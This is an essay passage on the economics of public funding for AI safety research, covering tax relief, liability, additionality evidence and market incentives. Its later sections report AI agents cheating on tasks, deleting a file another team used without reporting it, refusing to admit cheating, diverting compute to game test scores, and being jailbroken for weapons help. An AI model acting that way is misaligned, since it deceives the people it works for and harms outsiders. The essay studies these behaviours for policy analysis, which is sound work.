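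Economists have two main ways of valuing something that nobody buys. One is to look for related prices. Officials planning a better road can work out how much time it would save drivers and value that time using wages. For AI, they could start with what companies spend on recovering from cyberattacks. The other is contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay if there were a market. Economists have used it to value the Royal Theatre in Copenhagen and English public libraries. Critics doubt the answers because people have usually never thought about the question. This problem would be much worse in a survey about cutting the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, because most people are less familiar with such risks than with libraries.

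People's votes can also reveal preferences that their purchases don't. Rushton describes "ethical preferences", such as wanting the government to support an orchestra because it seems right, without any wish to attend. In a 1980s survey, the economist Edwin West found some support for arts funding even among people who never went to the subsidised performances. Someone can similarly buy the cheapest chatbot and vote for strict safety rules without being a hypocrite, because their own purchase won't make the world noticeably safer, while a law would apply to every developer.

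### Choices already in the baseline

The hands-off baseline still includes government policy, because it assumes ordinary law, and much of that law affects how much safety research developers do.

Liability is the clearest case. The operator has a reason to buy the £100,000 control if the owner of the damaged servers can recover its losses from the operator, but not if the law makes recovery impossible. Predicting what the market will fund therefore partly means predicting what courts will decide. Company law also matters, because shareholders in a limited company can't normally lose more than they have invested. This is one reason a developer may take too little care to prevent a disaster whose damage would exceed its assets. Limited liability is a legal privilege that Parliament made generally available to British companies only in 1855, though it is useful and few economists would abolish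 it.

Patents also favour some kinds of research over others. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train models can patent it, use it to cut its own costs and charge rivals for a licence. It can also try to patent a way of making models less useful to terrorists, but the people this protects won't buy licences, so the patent earns little unless rivals have a reason to buy them.

The rules about training data are still in dispute. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) points out that developers build models from writing, pictures and software that other people put online, and leave those people with much of the cost. OpenAI collected the fees for its image generator DALL-E 2, and the artists whose work made it possible received none of them. The paper proposes a public trust that would license the data in return for a share of developers' revenue. This would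 leave developers with less money, so a government that lets them use the data for free is helping them in a way that doesn't appear in any budget.

General research tax relief does appear in budgets, and it pays for work on capabilities as well as safety. Governments offer it mainly to fill the copying gap, since, as Rushton notes, a patent protects a particular design but not the new ideas it gives other firms. Britain's main scheme gives companies a credit of 20% of their eligible research spending. The credit is taxable, so it is worth about 15p per £1 spent to a company that pays corporation tax at 25%. A project has to seek an advance in science or technology by resolving some real uncertainty, but it doesn't have to improve safety, so training a model to write better software can qualify on the same terms as training it not to hide its mistakes.

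Suppose a developer in Britain spends £90 million on eligible capability research and £10 million on eligible safety research. The relief is worth £13.5 million for capabilities and £1.5 million for safety. If the government then offered a £2 million grant for safety, the developer's capability work would still get almost four times as much public support as its safety work, but newspapers would probably describe the grant as state intervention in AI research.

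The usual argument for relief still applies to capability research, because it can lead to better medicines and cheaper software, and rivals copy it. Relief also means officials don't have to pick projects. But a flat rate gives all research the same support, whatever its effect on outsiders. If some capability work makes attacks easier, the government is helping to pay for a danger that it may later pay safety researchers to reduce.

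A government could instead give safety work a higher rate of tax relief, or exclude the most dangerous capability work from relief. Unlike a grant, excluding work would save public money. As with a spending rule, developers would have an incentive to relabel their work, and some could move their research to a country with more generous relief. Still, a government that considers only new grants overlooks some cheaper options.

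### Whether the status quo deserves a head start

Murphy and Nagel argue in *The Myth of Ownership* that property is the product of laws and conventions, and that taxes are a central part of those laws. On their view, a tax doesn't take away something that people owned independently of the law. They therefore reject the common view that a subsidy needs a special justification because it takes money from its rightful owners, while leaving things alone needs none.

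*The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of the book, sets out the reasoning. Pretax income means income in the absence of taxes. Without taxes there would be no government, without government there would be anarchy, and in anarchy nobody would have any income. Strictly speaking, then, pretax income does not exist, so nobody can be entitled to all of it. Murphy and Nagel conclude that people should judge a tax system by its outcomes, not by how much it takes from each person.

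The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument about American courts in the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. He thought that judges of the period treated the existing distribution of wealth as natural and government inaction as neutral, although property and contract law had done much to produce that distribution. David Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* disputes this as history, and Sunstein has since said that his original article was not a work of legal history. The point about baselines can hold even if the history is wrong, because a legislature that decides not to change the liability rules for AI has chosen to keep the existing ones.

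Libertarians have a serious reply, which is that people have moral rights to property that the law ought to respect. Mises Review imagines somebody answering a protest against censorship by saying that free speech is only a legal category, so the protesters have no liberty to lose. Most people would find this answer absurd because they, too, believe that people have moral rights the law ought to respect.

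Huemer (2017), in *Is Wealth Redistribution a Rights Violation?*, attacks the claim that people wouldn't have their income without the state. Suppose an extortionist forces you to buy some yarn. You knit it into sweaters, sell them at a profit and use the money to meet the extortionist's next demand. You would never have earned the money without the yarn, but the extortionist is still violating your rights. Huemer thinks taxation, even to pay for the police, likewise violates rights because it forces people to hand over things they mostly acquired legitimately.

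The yarn example defeats one version of the argument, because helping someone earn money doesn't by itself entitle the helper to take it. But it works partly because everyone can tell who owns the sweaters. Without a law, nobody could say how long a patent should last or what shareholders owe when their company can't pay its victims. Much of an AI developer's wealth depends on such rules, so it is harder to say what the developer would own under natural rights alone.

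Huemer's view also leaves some room for a safety subsidy, because a good enough reason can outweigh a right. In another of Huemer's examples, Jon needs to get to hospital and the only available car belongs to a stranger. Sue hotwires it, drives Jon there and then drives around the mountains for fun. The hospital trip may be justified, but the mountain drive isn't. An opera subsidy looks much like the mountain drive. A subsidy that substantially lowered the chance of a catastrophe would be closer to the hospital trip, provided that voluntary funding wouldn't be enough, just as no other car was available to Sue. A libertarian could reasonably demand strong evidence on both points.

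The libertarian objection is weaker against a levy on developers than against a tax on everyone. Huemer defends property that people acquired without violating anybody else's rights. If a developer earned part of its profit by exposing outsiders to a danger they never accepted, that part may not qualify. Huemer also argues that a truck driver who delivers parts for an agreed fee has no further claim on what the factory makes from them. That is convincing for the driver, but many of the writers and artists whose work went into AI models never agreed to any fee.

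None of this changes how additionality is calculated. Economists can predict what would happen without a subsidy and still think that outcome would be unfair, just as a medical researcher can compare a drug with no treatment without recommending no treatment. But officials should say which laws they are holding fixed, because a grant programme might have an additionality of 80% under today's liability rules and only 40% if stricter rules made developers do more of the same work themselves.

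The arguments of Murphy, Nagel and Sunstein matter more when the evidence is poor, because people often default to the status quo. A government that won't fund safety research until someone proves that it works should also ask for proof that its tax relief for capability research works, especially since the tax relief is the larger payment.

### Properties that mix taste and safety

Many properties of AI systems benefit both customers and outsiders. A chatbot that doesn't invent facts is more useful to the person asking, and it also makes that person less likely to spread false rumours to others. If customers will already pay for the whole of a research project, a larger benefit to outsiders does not strengthen the case for subsidising it.

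Consider two projects that cost £1 million each, and suppose that a developer can charge customers the full value of any improvement. The first is worth £1.2 million to customers and £5 million to outsiders. The developer will do it anyway, so a subsidy would add nothing. The second is worth £800,000 to customers and £400,000 to outsiders. Its total value exceeds its cost, but the developer would lose £200,000 on it and won't do it without help. A subsidy of a little over £200,000 would get it done, and this would be worthwhile as long as raising the tax did less than £200,000 of economic damage. Officials should therefore look for projects that are slightly unprofitable and also protect outsiders, which may not be the ones with the largest public benefits.

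Customers' tastes can also work against safety. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model flattered users too much, although the users who had tested it seemed to like it. If flattery only wastes the user's time, the case for intervening is Musgrave's, and a government that subsidised blunter chatbots would be overruling people for their own good. If a flattering chatbot encourages a user to hurt somebody, the victim's complaint does not depend on the user's taste. Research on how flattery leads to violence could therefore pass Hume's test, but research on the ideal amount of praise would not.

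Officials can sometimes separate the part of a model's behavior that affects public safety from the part that is a matter of private taste. For example, refusing to help with a cyberattack protects the public, while the choice between an apology, a lecture and a one-word refusal is a matter of taste. Public money can pay for research that makes the refusal hard to get around, and developers can compete on how the model words it.

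### When people disagree about harm

Hume's test requires an aim that everyone has reason to share, but people disagree about some of the things an AI system might do wrong. Korinek and Balwit begin with the theoretical difficulty. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority votes can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that, under conditions most people would consider reasonable, no method can always combine individual preferences into a complete and consistent ranking unless it lets one person dictate the result. Nobody can therefore simply give an AI system society's preferences.

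Korinek and Balwit suggest settling for a partial ranking, in which people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing which of those is worse. An AI system is socially aligned if it respects the rankings society agrees on. Where society doesn't agree, people may want developers to be free to choose. Larger groups tend to agree on less, but Korinek and Balwit think nearly everyone in the world would rank avoiding human extinction above extinction.

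Governments can therefore sensibly start with research whose aims people mostly agree on, such as preventing engineered epidemics or stopping AI agents from escaping their operators. Research on making chatbots politically balanced is more open to Brighouse's suspicion, since people who disagree about politics will also disagree about what counts as balanced. The British government seems to have reasoned similarly in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

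Leaving out disputed harms has a drawback, because people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. In 2022, Korinek and Balwit cited avoiding active discrimination against minorities as an example of something society generally wants. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not promote. Many researchers who work on bias would say they are enforcing the principle Korinek and Balwit described. A job applicant whom a model unfairly rejects is an outsider to the sale of that model, just as the owner of a hacked server is. Since people with different politics can use the same methods to measure such errors, a government could reasonably fund those methods and leave the choice of standard to legislation.

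Aims that people share can also conflict. A developer that reads every conversation may catch someone planning to make a biological weapon, but it also intrudes on millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Nearly everyone wants both security and privacy, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. Research that improved both, such as a way to detect dangerous requests without storing conversations, would be easier to defend to all of them than research that increased security by reducing privacy.

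A taxpayer may share the aim of avoiding an AI catastrophe but disagree about the facts and think the danger is science fiction. Funding research on it doesn't favour anybody's view of the good life, so this taxpayer can't object on grounds of neutrality. They can object that the evidence is weak. Hume's standard allows this objection because it requires an argument for neutral spending to be coherent and fit the available evidence. Even if the aim is popular, a government still has to show that the research is likely to help.

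## How much safety research developers fund on their own

To predict what a subsidy would add, a government needs to know how much safety research developers already do. Outsiders can only estimate this, because accounting rules require listed companies to report their total spending on research and development but not how much of it goes to safety.

### What the figures measure

Fox estimated in March 2025 that companies, universities and donors worldwide spent under $300 million a year on alignment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Less than 2% of that quarter's revenue would have paid for a year of all that research. The comparison is a little unfair, because Fox counted only alignment and spending has probably grown since.

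Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. It therefore has to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Trustees with no financial stake in the company generally choose a majority of its directors. This structure allows Anthropic to spend more on safety than would be best for its shareholders, but doesn't require it to spend any particular amount.

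Mowshowitz's ten takeaways from Anthropic's prospectus include $131 billion in hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, but no safety budget. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and concludes that the company won't slow the development of more powerful models unless the rest of the industry does too. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so Anthropic may behave better than the document suggests. But if a company known for safety expects investors to dislike costly safety commitments, its rivals probably feel at least as much pressure from investors.

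Promises of computing power are also an unreliable measure of how much safety research developers fund. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its safety team for superhuman systems a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It later disbanded the team, and *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received the promised share.

Published papers are easier to count than spending. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It used an AI model to help identify those about safety and reliability. Company researchers wrote or co-wrote 383 safety and reliability papers, or about 73 a year. After an adjustment for shared authorship, these topics made up 16% of the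 companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

Developers may spend much more or much less than 16% of their research budgets on safety, since one paper can require thousands of chips and another only a laptop. The count includes alignment research that helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful, which the companies had good reason to do anyway. It leaves out unpublished work and system cards, the documents in which developers report their safety tests of a new model. Strauss and colleagues also found signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, possibly because it didn't want competitors to see its results, so fewer papers may not mean less research.

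The subjects of the papers may reveal more than the total. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks.

| Subject | Companies' papers | Universities' papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 2.3 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and cheating | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
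| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |

Companies wrote almost as many papers as universities about invented facts and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. They wrote far fewer about misinformation, spam and phishing, which mostly harm other people. One would expect this pattern if developers fund the research their customers value. The numbers are small, though, and many of the papers aren't mainly about safety. The gap in medicine may exist simply because many universities have medical schools.

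### Why the total may not rise when a developer does more

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much safety a market will pay for. In the game, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The model sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms bear the cost of these mistakes, and either they or the provider can reduce it by paying for more safety training.

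The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Each agency then decides how much extra training on its own data to pay for, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency will agree to a higher fee for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest even though accidents cost it nothing directly.

Each agency wants a certain total level of safety, *k*ₘ, at which one more unit of training would cost as much as it saved. If the provider does *n* units, the agency does only what is still missing:

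agency's own training = *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*, or nothing if the provider has already done enough

The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training is less useful to a travel agency than training on the agency's own data. The target *k*ₘ rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of training.

An invented example shows what this means for a subsidy. Accidents cost each of ten agencies £400,000 a year divided by its total units of safety. A unit of training costs an agency £1,000, so each agency aims for 20 units. A unit costs the provider only £500, but *ρ* is one half, so 25 units of the provider's training are worth 5 units to each agency.

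If the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, the provider stops at 25 units. Going up to 36 would save each agency another £1,000 on its own training, or £10,000 in all. The provider would receive half of that, £5,000, in higher fees, but the extra 11 units would cost it £5,500. The provider and the agencies together would gain from going all the way to 100 units. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, because the agencies would jointly be willing to pay for the extra work but they bargain separately, which doesn't produce the payment.

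Suppose the government now pays half of the provider's costs.

| | No subsidy | Government pays 50% | Government pays 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of training by the provider | 25 | 100 | 464 |
| What these are worth to each agency | 5 | 10 | 21.5 |
| Units each agency adds | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Total safety at each agency | 20 | 20 | 21.5 |
| Cost to the government | £0 | about £25,000 | about £185,000 |

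With the 50% subsidy, the provider does four times as much safety training, but the agencies are only as safe as before because each has cut its own training by 5 units. An official who looked only at the provider's accounts would conclude that the subsidy had worked very well. The agencies save £50,000 between them and the provider's extra training costs £37,500, so the same level of safety now costs less. That is a gain, but a safety subsidy is meant to increase safety.

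Total safety starts to rise only when the government pays more than 75% of the provider's costs, because by then the agencies have no spending left to cut. Subsidising the agencies would be far cheaper. If the government paid about 14% of their training costs, they would aim for 21.5 units each, and the bill would be about £24,000 instead of £185,000.

A case for more than 20 units would have to rest on the harm that accidents do to travellers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. Tsoy finds that this competition generally makes firms invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits. If the agencies' services are moderately interchangeable, the most profitable level for the industry is 10 units. Counting travellers' gains from cheaper holidays raises the best level to a little over 19.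 Neither figure includes the harm to travellers from accidents.

In Tsoy's model, making developers liable does not necessarily increase safety spending. If a law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and nobody's safety spending changes. New liability for harm that nobody currently pays for can increase safety spending, but it also makes the whole business less profitable and leaves less money to invest.

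Tsoy studies only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risk. This exclusion matters a great deal because the agencies cut money they were already spending to avoid accidents that would cost them. A travel agency spends nothing on making sure that its chatbot can't help someone build a biological weapon, so it has nothing to cut when the provider does more. Clients are therefore less likely to offset a subsidy for that work by cutting their own spending. The provider could still cut its spending, as argued in the forum post on equilibrium, and evidence from other industries shows how often companies do.

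### Can prices restrain a misaligned agent?

Tsoy's firms deal with an AI model that makes mistakes, whereas Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices could restrain AI agents that pursue the wrong goal. Each firm in Pinter's model gives an agent some computing capacity. The agent can use it for productive work or divert some of it to a task that nobody authorised, such as getting a high score on a test without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

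When agents at every firm divert capacity, less useful AI work gets done. Firms then want fewer workers at the existing wage, so wages fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Since the agents give some weight to profit, they divert less than they would if wages had stayed the same, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

But diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm at once. Pinter gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example of how one firm's agents can harm others. A disaster destroys income but doesn't affect the agent's score, so as disaster becomes more likely, productive work becomes less attractive than before relative to cheating, and agents divert still more. In one illustration, where a disaster would destroy 99% of output, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3% of capacity, with a roughly 14%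 chance of disaster, or about 87%, with disaster close to certain.

These numbers illustrate the theory and aren't forecasts. Pinter asked leading AI models for more realistic values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. That is only slightly reassuring, because nobody has measured these quantities and AI models have no special information about them.

In Pinter's model, firms would spend too little on controlling their agents. An owner who invests takes the risk of a common disaster as given, because one firm can hardly change it, and so ignores the protection that its own caution gives everyone else. In the illustration, research that reduced the weight agents give to the score by 30% would end diversion, and firms that hadn't paid for the research would benefit as much as those that had.

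Spending more on verification may not help by itself. In one version of the model, owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to their agents. When every firm does this, wages rise. This makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Pinter finds that people can still be better off if all firms together move a little money from AI capacity to verification. A subsidy could bring about that shift, but so could a rule or a tax on capacity.

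The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes two incentives that neither model includes. Developers have reason to keep important information to themselves, and the pace of development can lead them to put speed ahead of managing risk. Both can cause a market failure, because rivals can't use safety methods that a developer keeps secret, and people outside the company are less protected when it rushes.

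### What developers have done

Developers sometimes give up sales for safety. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

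Customers would have disliked both faults. A bank doesn't want an agent that lies to its staff or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had lawsuits to fear after the break-in at Hugging Face. A company that cared only about profit might well have made the same decision. A model that customers loved but that endangered only other people would better test a developer's motives. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos comes closer to that test, since plenty of customers would have paid for a model so good at finding security flaws.

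One shelved model is also weak evidence about the industry as a whole. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on how often their agents cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Some of the figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

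| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Both sell agents to businesses, which don't want their files deleted, so the low rates suggest that commercial incentives can limit cheating. But Google and SpaceX sell to businesses too, and the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, although the company has the same managers and shareholders, and faces the same courts, for all of them. Commercial incentives evidently leave developers a lot of freedom to decide how much cheating to tolerate in a particular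 product.

Customers may not have known about the differences. InternetUA reports that most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, which makes it hard to compare different companies' models. Now that buyers can see the rates side by side, the worst models may lose sales and their developers may spend more on fixing them. If that happens, a government could get developers to pay for safety research themselves by funding the publication of test results, which would cost much less than the research.

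A model that gets a low score on these tasks may still behave badly on others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in a study published by July. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Gray Swan tested some newer models on different tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that developers fix the cheating that ordinary customers meet before the cheating that might matter most in an attack. The scores also don't measure what any developer spent, because a low score can come from expensive research, a lucky choice of training method or a rival's published paper.

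Gray Swan also tests safeguards that protect people who aren't customers. In its tests, a single attempt to get help with a biological weapon succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. Customers have little reason to pay for these safeguards, yet both developers have clearly put work into them, which is hard to explain if developers fund only what customers want. Fear of regulation and scandal is probably part of the reason, and their employees' beliefs may be another part. Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' interest in catastrophic risks partly to a philosophy that many AI researchers share.

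The safeguards still leave a lot of risk. If each attempt independently has a 2.9% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 77% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account. A better safeguard would greatly benefit the public, but OpenAI already has one of the best scores and would gain few customers by improving it.

### Which work developers have reason to fund

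Developers have the strongest reason to fund research that makes a product do what its buyer wants, such as research on how to stop agents from deceiving the people they work for. Their clients also have reason to pay for some of it, so a subsidy could replace spending by both. The work may still benefit other people. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in research from August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If so, when a developer trains its models not to cheat, even for commercial reasons, it may also be reducing a danger to the public at no cost to the government.

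Developers also fund some research on weapons safeguards and on keeping agents under control, but the amount depends on things that can change quickly, such as the threat of new laws and the convictions of senior staff. A baseline that assumes current spending will continue could be badly wrong in a few years. Pinter's argument applies here too, because each developer can assume it has little effect on the overall chance of a disaster.

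Developers have the least reason to study the harm their products do after release. A developer that finds out its chatbot manipulates lonely users has to fix a popular product, and lawyers may use the finding against it in court. Strauss and colleagues describe secrecy about such harms as an economically rational response to lawsuits and competition. Heavier liability, which should make developers more careful, could therefore also make them less willing to investigate. Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers on flattery, persuasion and related behaviour in more than five years, and none on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots.

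A grant for university researchers would replace very little private money in this area. But it might not produce much research unless the researchers can also see what people ask and how models respond, and the developers hold those records. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to them, with legal protection for companies that share them.

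## Whether public money adds research or replaces it

Governments have subsidised AI safety research for only a few years, so most of the evidence on how much research a subsidy adds comes from other industries. Even there, this effect is hard to measure. A company that wins a research grant often does more research afterwards, but it may have won because it was already expanding. The most convincing studies therefore compare companies that were nearly identical until some of them received public money because of a rule or a ranking.

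### Companies on either side of a line

Britain gives companies tax relief for research, and in 2008 small and medium-sized companies got a much better rate than large ones. That August, the government doubled the size limit for the better rate, allowing companies with assets of up to €86 million to qualify. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020), in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, compared 5,888 companies whose assets in 2007 were within €25 million of the new limit. After the change, companies just below the limit spent about £60,000 a year more on research than companies just above it, compared with an average of £74,000 before the change.

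Some companies below the asset limit didn't qualify because the rules also covered staff, sales and ownership. After adjusting for this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues concluded that the better rate more than doubled research spending and that patents rose by about 60%. Only 329 of the companies reported any research in the three years after the change, so the result depends on a fairly small group. In the final version, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) attribute the large effects to companies that were short of cash.

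Rao and Simcoe, in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, report that this study implies £2.30 of added research for each £1 of tax the government gave up. Guceri and Liu (2019), in *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D*, studied the same reform with a different method and got about £1. Each £1 of tax given up therefore added between £1 and £2.30 of research, which is good value but an imprecise estimate. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also give a figure of £1.50 for large companies, but they calculated it from an assumed response and warn against applying their results to companies of every size.

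Grants can also attract private money instead of replacing it, as those from the US Department of Energy seem to have done. The department ranks small companies that apply for research grants and funds those above a cut-off. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared applicants close to the cut-off and found that a first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), the chance rose from 10% to 19%. Winners also produced more patents and earned more revenue, although venture capital isn't the same thing as research spending.

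The first grants were usually about $150,000, and winners could apply nine months later for about $1 million more. The second grant had almost no measurable effect, according to Howell's NBER summary of this work, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Nearly 40% of the first-round winners never applied for it, and a disproportionate number of those had found venture capital. The rules excluded companies that had changed their business strategy or were mostly investor-owned, so some of the most promising companies did not apply.

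### Where public money replaces private money

The energy grants belong to a larger programme, Small Business Innovation Research, which 11 federal agencies run. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found a much less favourable result for this programme: each grant dollar replaced a dollar of the company's own research spending, which means an additionality of zero. Companies that do more research tend to win more grants, so Wallsten used several equations to separate this tendency from the effect of the grants.

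An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains how public money could replace private spending. Officials may choose the most commercially promising applications, which companies are most likely to pay for themselves. The agency can then point to successful products that would have existed anyway. Howell's findings are consistent with this explanation. The gains came from small, young companies that were new to the programme, while awards to larger companies that had already won many seem to have displaced private investment.

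In *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (2025), Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on large companies. They grouped companies in 19 countries by industry and size, and followed each group's research spending from 2000 to 2021 as its tax relief changed. On average, $1 of relief led to about 60 cents of added research.

Companies' responses varied widely around the average. When tax relief made research 1% cheaper, small and medium-sized companies that weren't research-intensive increased their research by more than 1.5%. The increase was 1.1 percentage points smaller for companies with at least 250 employees and 0.8 points smaller for research-intensive ones. It was essentially zero for companies that were both large and research-intensive. Large companies adjust more slowly, but Appelt and colleagues still found a wide gap in the long run.

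*The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about 20 years of studies and concludes that public support generally increases total research. It also describes earlier reviews with more mixed results. In one, about 60% of studies found that public support increased companies' own research spending. Another combined 52 studies, allowed for the fact that striking results are easier to publish, and found that public support doesn't reduce companies' own spending but doesn't raise it much either. For a grant, that would mean an additionality of roughly 1.

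### Old work under a new name

Most of these studies depend on what companies report as research. A company can sometimes claim a subsidy by renaming work it already does, which economists call relabelling.

China's InnoCom programme gave companies a strong reason to relabel other spending as research. From 2008, a company with sales of 50 to 200 million yuan could cut its profit tax from 25% to 15% if it spent at least 4% of its sales on research and met some other conditions. A company with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3.5 million could reach 4% by recording 500,000 yuan of management costs as research. It would save 1 million yuan in tax without doing any new research.

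Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that a suspiciously large number of companies reported just enough research to qualify for a tax cut. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, and the other expenses in that category fell sharply at the qualifying thresholds, as one would expect if companies were relabelling them as research. Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2% of reported research was actually other spending. Rao and Simcoe think the share would probably be lower in countries with weaker incentives and better auditing.

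A tax credit for AI safety could have a higher share, because much research, such as work to stop chatbots inventing facts, improves both safety and the product. A developer could honestly call this work safety research to claim the credit, even though it could also call it product development.

Suppose a developer spends £100 million on research that is only about safety and £300 million on research that serves both safety and other purposes. A 20% tax credit for safety-only research should cost the government £20 million. If the developer also claims for half of the mixed research, the cost rises to £50 million, and the extra £30 million pays for no additional research. Tax inspectors would have trouble noticing, since all £400 million would count as research either way. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could use patents to check that companies were really inventing more, but patents wouldn't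 help much here because developers have little reason to patent many safety methods.

Chen and colleagues found that when companies can easily relabel other spending as research, a programme with a spending threshold can work better than a credit open to every company, because inspectors can concentrate on fewer companies. Only a few developers train leading AI models, so a government could audit them all. It could also restrict the credit to topics with little commercial value, such as testing whether models would help someone make a biological weapon. But officials would then be choosing research topics, which a tax credit is supposed to leave to companies.

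### What carries over to AI developers

The leading AI developers are large and research-intensive, like the companies that responded least to tax relief. Rao and Simcoe note that small companies may respond more because they find it harder to borrow, partly since banks can't easily take knowledge as collateral. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, so a £5 million grant wouldn't allow it to do anything it couldn't already afford.

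Anthropic is only about five years old, which might count in favour of subsidising it. *The Bang for the Buck* (Ignaszak, Robbins and Sedláček, 2025) found that a dollar of research incentives raises economic growth most when it goes to young companies rather than small ones. But the paper measured growth, and a subsidy could increase a developer's growth without making its models safer.

A better reason to expect some response from developers is that a safety credit would make safety research cheaper relative to capability research, whereas the tax studies mostly cover relief for research in general. A developer could move a team from capability research to safety research without increasing its total research budget. That would add safety research, and Appelt and colleagues' result for large companies doesn't rule it out. But a developer's clients may cut their own safety spending when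 the developer does more, as the travel agencies did in Tsoy's model.

University groups and non-profits are more like Howell's start-ups. AISI's Challenge Fund awards of £50,000 to £200,000 are about the size of the first energy grants, and many research groups can't begin a project without funding. Money seems to matter more than official approval. Santoleri and colleagues (2024) found that European grants helped small companies by easing cash shortages, while companies that received only a "quality stamp" did no better than before.

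Outside researchers may have other funders too, but the source of the money affects what happens to the results. Howell and four colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities who lost federal funding. They published less but became twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, partly because they had moved to private funders, who more often kept the results for commercial use. If a government stopped paying for outside safety research and developers took over the funding, total spending might hardly fall, but other developers might never see the results.

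### Scarce researchers and computing power

A subsidy can increase spending on research without increasing research by the same amount. Most research spending goes on salaries, as Goolsbee (1998) explains in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, and the number of scientists can't rise quickly. When the government pays for more research, employers compete for existing scientists and bid up their pay.

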